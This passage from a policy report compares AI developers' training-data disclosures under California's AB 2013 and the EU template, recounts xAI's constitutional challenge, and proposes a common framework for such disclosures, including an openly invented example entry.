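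Different coverage may explain part of the gap, because the Californian document has to cover models released since 2022, and the earliest Claude models were probably trained on much less text than Opus 5. The difference in dates is a weaker explanation. As Johnston notes, Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so a leading developer was unlikely to be using only billions in 2026.

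Anthropic's Californian list of data types includes text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data, but not audio. Johnston suspected an omission because Claude has a voice mode. The European summary doesn't count audio either, but it mentions speech-to-text models, so Anthropic may have counted recordings only as text in both documents.

OpenAI's California documentation mentions synthetic data in one sentence, while its European documentation names three of the models that generated data for GPT-6 Astra. The European form has a field for those names, whereas California's law requires only that developers disclose whether they used synthetic data generation.

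According to Popular AI, OpenAI says in its California document that it began collecting data around 2018. That date matches its European summary for GPT-5.5 but not the one for GPT-6 Astra, which goes back to 2013. OpenAI may have calculated the period differently or may not have updated the California document for the newer model.

The European form may explain the better answers, but so may the EU's power to impose far larger fines than California can. A company facing those fines would take more care.

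But the size of the fine can't explain differences within a single European summary, where the model, date and possible fine are the same for every answer. In its summary, Anthropic ticked a specific range for the amount of text, but filled the open field for crawled domains with types of site and endings such as ".com". A tick box is harder to answer vaguely than an open field, and under AB 2013 developers answer every item in their own words.

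### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it during the case. The company makes three constitutional arguments.

The first concerns trade secrets. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because competitors don't know them. In its example, many developers might collect legal rulings from court websites, but one that also used less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, could build a better model. If that developer had to name its sources, rivals could copy its choices. xAI says forced disclosure would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation.

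xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to it. In xAI's view, consumers care about how well a model performs, so a list of datasets would mainly help competitors.

xAI calls the law too vague to follow. It says a developer can't know whether a high-level summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

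California replies that the summaries are factual product information, so a less demanding First Amendment test applies. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers also argue that a general account of the data is enough to comply, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret the law would force it to reveal.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

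The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. That test requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest without being more extensive than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use information about training data. But he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning this argument later, when the court has more evidence about how useful the summaries are.

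On vagueness, Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" isn't very clear by itself, but found that the law's list of topics makes up for it. He added that xAI seemed to use the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. He didn't decide whether the law covers all data used in development or only training data, because that depends partly on how the industry uses the terms. Evidence of that usage may be hard to interpret because the industry's vocabulary is inconsistent.

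The disclosures published so far could help either xAI or California. Bernal's example of a useful disclosure was one that tells a consumer whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data, which OpenAI's broad categories wouldn't do. If such categories satisfy the law, xAI will struggle to show that it must reveal any secrets, but California will also find it harder to show that the summaries help consumers. If the law requires more detail, the summaries become more useful, but xAI's trade-secret argument also gets stronger.

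xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Outside groups supported California, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues for a relaxed First Amendment standard when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to block enforcement temporarily, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime. Developers still have to publish their summaries.

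## What would a common framework have to specify?

The European form sets the questions and California's law sets the topics, but both let developers define some of the terms. A common framework would have to define those terms in advance. The mismatches between disclosures suggest that it needs rules on at least five points: which model and training stages a disclosure covers, how to classify sources, at what point in the pipeline to measure dataset size, whose labour to include, and how to mark a missing answer.

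### The minimum rules

A statement should name one version of a model and the model it was built on, if there is one. A bank that trained DeepSeek's R1 on customer emails would then have to name R1 and link to DeepSeek's statement. Training stages are harder to specify because developers disagree about where mid-training begins and ends. Each developer could report the data for every stage under its own stage names, and add a total for everything from the first training step to release. Readers could then compare the totals even if developers drew the boundaries differently.

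The framework also has to specify how far back developers must trace their data. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generated training data for K2-Horizon, but the K2 Team can't list what those two models were trained on. A workable rule would require developers to describe the data their model was trained on and name the datasets and models that data came from, without tracing those sources any further.

Sources are hard to classify because a single heading has to cover several facts. A better framework would have separate fields for how the developer obtained the data, who wrote the final text and what permission the developer had. Each token would get one value in each field, so the shares in every field would add up to 100%.

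Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers from earlier sections, trained on the same trillion tokens but reported different shares of public and synthetic data. With separate fields for how they obtained the data and who wrote the final text, both would report that 90% came from public datasets and 10% was licensed, and that people wrote 70% of the final text and models wrote 30%.

A framework could require three size figures: how much data the developer gathered, how much it kept, and how much the model processed, counting repeats. For text, it should also require the size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Alder's 12 trillion tokens and Birch's 9.6 trillion represent the same text, so their size in bytes is the same. Byte counts do depend on the language, because the usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi one, so they work best for comparing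 datasets with a similar mix of languages.

The count of labour should include everyone paid to write, label, rank or check data for the model, whether they are staff, freelancers or a vendor's workers. Users' unpaid ratings would be listed separately, and red teaming would count only if the developer trained on the results. Pay should be reported as workers' hourly earnings, because the price of a task also includes the vendor's costs and profit.

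Finally, a blank field can mean that the developer has nothing to report, doesn't know, or won't say. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that developers state explicitly when a field doesn't apply or they have no information. Bommasani and colleagues recommend keeping undisclosed fields visible and, if possible, giving a reason. Using separate marks for "none", "unknown" and "withheld" would follow both recommendations. It would also distinguish IBM's "none" from Writer's "unknown", which earned the same point for pay and protections in the 2025 Transparency Index.

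### A completed entry

Here is how Alder might describe a small dataset made from web pages about bicycle repair. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Workshop Questions, version 1.2 |
| Model and stage | Alder-3, second of three stages (Alder calls it "mid-training") |
| Derived from | Common Crawl, July 2025 collection |
| Route | Public dataset, 100% |
| Original collector | CCBot |
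| Final text written by | A model, 100% (Alder-2) |
| Permission | No agreements with site owners; Alder relies on copyright exceptions |
| Processing | Removed duplicates, rewrote pages as questions and answers, checked a sample |
| Filter settings | Withheld, because competitors could copy them |
| Text gathered | 6 gigabytes |
| Text kept | 2 gigabytes, or 500 million tokens with Alder's tokeniser |
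| Text processed in training | 1.5 billion tokens, in three passes |
| Paid labour | 2,000 hours by workers at the vendor Cedar, who checked 40,000 answers |
| Hourly pay | Unknown; Cedar did not report it |
| Usage data | None |

The owner of a bicycle site could see from this that CCBot is the crawler to block and that a model rewrote the pages. Someone studying working conditions would know that the work took place and which company to ask about pay. Describing a large model might take hundreds of entries like this, so most readers would rely on the totals.

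### What the existing proposals settle

Bommasani and colleagues drew six principles from the successes and failures of social media reports. Developers should publish their reports in one central place, structure them clearly, and supply the context readers need. Someone other than the developer should decide what the reports cover, the indicators should be standard, and developers should explain how they calculated each figure. The principles help in judging a framework, but they leave most of the detailed choices open. If Alder and Birch both explained how they count tokens, readers would know that the methods differ but still couldn't compare the figures.

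In *Sufficiently detailed?*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) proposed a blueprint for the European form, written for Open Future and Mozilla a year before the official version. They define a "data source" as where data comes from and a "dataset" as the processed and filtered result. These definitions suggest measuring a dataset's size after filtering.

The newest proposal, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), comes from NIST, the US standards agency. It offers draft templates for datasets and models, with a more detailed default version of each.

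| Point | Warso and colleagues | Blankvoort and colleagues | Amironesei and Dunietz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and stages | All stages, from pre-training to fine-tuning | Mark the model as new or modified, and link to the base model's summary | Separate templates for models and datasets, no fixed stages |
| Sources | Seven routes, plus each dataset's share of the total | No new categories | Separate fields for sources and acquisition methods |
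| Size | Works or tokens, with details of tokenisation, and gigabytes | No new rule | Optional, in any unit |
| Labour | How the developer recruited crowd workers, their tasks and checks on quality | No new rule | The annotators' role and how the developer handled agreement between them |
| Missing answers | No general rule | State them explicitly | "Unknown" or "no annotation" allowed in some fields |

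None of the three fully settles the source categories. The blueprint has separate headings for proprietary databases and for data acquired or licensed from third parties, but a licensed news archive could fit both. Warso and colleagues also name data workers as a source in their text, but the blueprint's list of routes has no heading for them.

The NIST draft has a useful rule about where information goes. If a document contains information that matches a field, that field must include or reference it, and must contain nothing irrelevant. With this rule, Writer would have had to mention its suppliers' masking of personal information under processing, not only in an answer about instructions to workers.

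But the draft is voluntary and deliberately flexible. Anyone can write a "profile" that adapts the templates to a particular use, and a profile can make fields stricter but not looser. A profile for large language models could therefore make size compulsory and fix where to measure it. Developers that followed different profiles could still publish documents that don't match. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and says the next revision may be the final one. It will then propose the text to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards.

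Machine-readable formats instead record a dataset's history step by step. The most widely used is Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons. In announcing version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant descriptions and that the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed them. Version 1.1, which Common Crawl has adopted, can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source, the processing steps, and the people or software responsible.

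A Croissant record for the bicycle page could show that CCBot collected it, Alder-2 rewrote it and a worker at Cedar checked it, so nobody would have to put the page under a single heading. Readers could sort the data by collector, author or method. But the format only helps if the developer publishes the record, and a company that names no datasets in its European summary is unlikely to publish each dataset's history.

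The standards body OASIS is developing a second format. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents a draft dated 7 May 2026, which was open for public review until 12 June. The draft builds on work by the Data & Trust Alliance, whose framework is already part of Hugging Face's model cards, according to OASIS. Microsoft is a founding member of the OASIS committee. If developers adopt different formats, someone will have to translate between them. The Alliance has already worked on mapping its standards to other initiatives.

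### Lessons from social media and accounting

Google published the first transparency report on government requests in 2010, and other technology companies followed, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance in 2013. The companies decided what to count and how. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this let them report unevenly and choose matters that made them look good, and that outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures. Companies could also easily stop reporting. New voluntary reporting by major platforms has fallen steeply since 2021, and X stopped updating its transparency centre.

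The European Union's Digital Services Act required large platforms to report specified indicators, in several cases using a specified method. Nineteen platforms reported in the first round. X's report showed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and four other languages. Readers could see the gap from these counts, without having to interpret a vague statement about investment in safety. A framework for training data could include a similar question about hours of paid labour by country.

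Financial reporting shows that shared definitions and a legal duty to report aren't enough by themselves to make figures reliable. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after abuses that contributed to the 1929 stock market crash. Public companies must file annual and quarterly reports and follow shared accounting principles. Even so, Enron and WorldCom became major accounting scandals. Congress responded in 2002, almost 70 years after the commission was created, with a law that tightened companies' internal controls and created a board to oversee audits and set standards for auditors.

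Training data is harder to account for than money in one respect, because it has no equivalent of the dollar. A token of poetry and a token of computer code count the same in a total but affect a model differently. Auditors could still examine download logs, contracts with data vendors and records of what the training software loaded, but they would need agreed definitions to decide whether a figure was wrong. The need for definitions is a good reason to standardise disclosures now, even though nobody routinely audits them.

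### When nobody can check the answers

Shen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect too much of data disclosure, and identify three fallacies behind this. They start by separating levels of disclosure according to what the developer hands over:

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data, such as its size, sources and processing |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain, such as licences, vendors and workers |
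| 2a | Answers to whether a particular document is in the data |
| 2b | Samples or parts of the data |
| 2c | All of the data |

The first fallacy, which Shen and colleagues call the specification gap, is to require disclosures that don't serve the stated goal. A novelist who wants to know whether a model trained on her book needs a level 2a disclosure, which no policy Shen and colleagues examined requires. To check whether the data represents a population, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. The completed entry above is level 1 throughout, so even a perfect set of such entries wouldn't tell the novelist whether the model trained on her book.

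The second mistake is to assume that a disclosure will be accurate when there may be no one to enforce it. Nutrition labels, a common model for AI transparency, are a discouraging example. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Shoppers could compare the vitamin figures on two packets, but there was a fair chance that at least one figure was wrong.

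Third, accurate information may not change what companies do. Shen and colleagues call this the "impact gap" in some places and the "outcome gap" in others. Readers may not understand a disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies can also respond by over-reporting. After the US required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty than under-reporting. A developer could similarly protect itself by declaring that all its datasets may contain copyrighted material, but authors would learn nothing useful from this.

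Checking a developer's answers from outside is difficult because a tester has to establish both whether the developer used the data it listed and whether it left anything out. To find an omission, the tester has to guess what to look for. Even then, the model's output is unreliable evidence. A model may have learned a passage without ever reproducing it, and researchers have shown that models can also produce passages word for word that weren't in their training data. Workers' pay and users' consent leave no trace in the model.

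Shen and colleagues discuss some technical remedies. A publisher can plant a unique sentence in its pages and later test whether a model has learned it. A developer can commit to a dataset before training by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, and then try to prove that it trained only on matching data. The NIST draft has an optional field for signed fingerprints. A fingerprint would reveal later changes to the data, but it wouldn't show that the description of the data was true. Proving what happened at every training step remains a research problem.

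Comparable statements can help even before these methods are ready, because a specific claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. If a developer reports "none" for pirated books, a single internal email can disprove it, as emails and testimony in *Kadrey v. Meta* did on other matters. Almost no leak could disprove a claim to have used "publicly available data." Readers can also check specific figures against each other. IBM's computing figures, for example, revealed what its figure of 12 trillion tokens counted.

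A neat table can make unchecked claims look more reliable than they are. An honest developer that reports 5% pirated material would look worse than a dishonest one that reports none. Regulators could reduce this risk by privately checking a few answers, starting with those developers would be most tempted to falsify. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers not to require unverifiable disclosures without also building some way to support them. For disclosures about pay, that could be a complaints system for workers, who know what they earned.

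### Objections to a common framework

Cost is the most practical objection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies had to build substantial internal systems to produce their reports, which a university or start-up might struggle to do. But small and public-interest developers have mostly completed the European form better than the largest companies, so size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A shared format could save work for developers that now have to answer separate questions in Europe and California.

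Some of the most useful information is easy to produce. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post supporting the Open Future and Mozilla blueprint, gives the example of FineWeb, a public dataset with pages from 4 million domains. The top 10,000 domains, or 0.25% of the total, supply 28% of the pages. A developer could generate a list of its top domains automatically, and outsiders could then investigate those sites. Tracing wages through several layers of contractors would take far more work, so it would make sense to require that only from the largest developers and accept "unknown" from the rest.

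Trade secrets are a stronger objection. *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024) proposed a compromise to a council that advises France's culture minister. Developers would describe their training data but could keep their filtering and tokenisation methods secret. They would give only general information about freely licensed or public-domain material. For other web material, they would list the addresses they crawled and when they crawled them.

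This compromise is a sensible starting point, and it fits the legal definition of a trade secret fairly well. Under EU law, information must be secret, be valuable because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Bensamoun and colleagues observe that it is hard to argue that Common Crawl meets this definition, since anyone can download it. But xAI argues in its California case that the choice of datasets is itself valuable, so the compromise wouldn't satisfy every developer.

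The compromise also makes disclosures less precise. If developers don't explain their filters, the list will include pages that they gathered and then discarded, which Bensamoun and colleagues accept. If they don't describe their tokenisers, readers can't compare token counts, although reporting bytes would largely solve that. The hardest case is each dataset's exact share of the total, which the blueprint would make public. Finding a good mix is expensive, so developers have reason to protect it. They could publish broad ranges and give the exact shares to a regulator.

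Another objection is that any set of categories will soon be out of date. Reinforcement learning tasks are part text and part software, and fit poorly under headings designed for web pages and books. A framework could record basic facts, such as who made the data and what they made it from, because these categories change more slowly than the names of training stages. When the categories have to change, developers could report under both the old and new versions for a year. Readers could then compare one year with the next, which was difficult after the Transparency Index changed most of its indicators in 2025.

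Finally, Hugging Face warns that a single format for web crawls, licensed archives, paid work and user conversations could obscure the details that matter most for each. For example, consent is central for private conversations but matters little for a collection of 19th-century novels. This is a good argument against asking a long list of identical questions about every dataset, but a weaker one against a short common core with extra questions for each type of source. With a common core, all developers would report scope, size and missing answers in the same way, but only those that used private conversations would have to explain how users consented.
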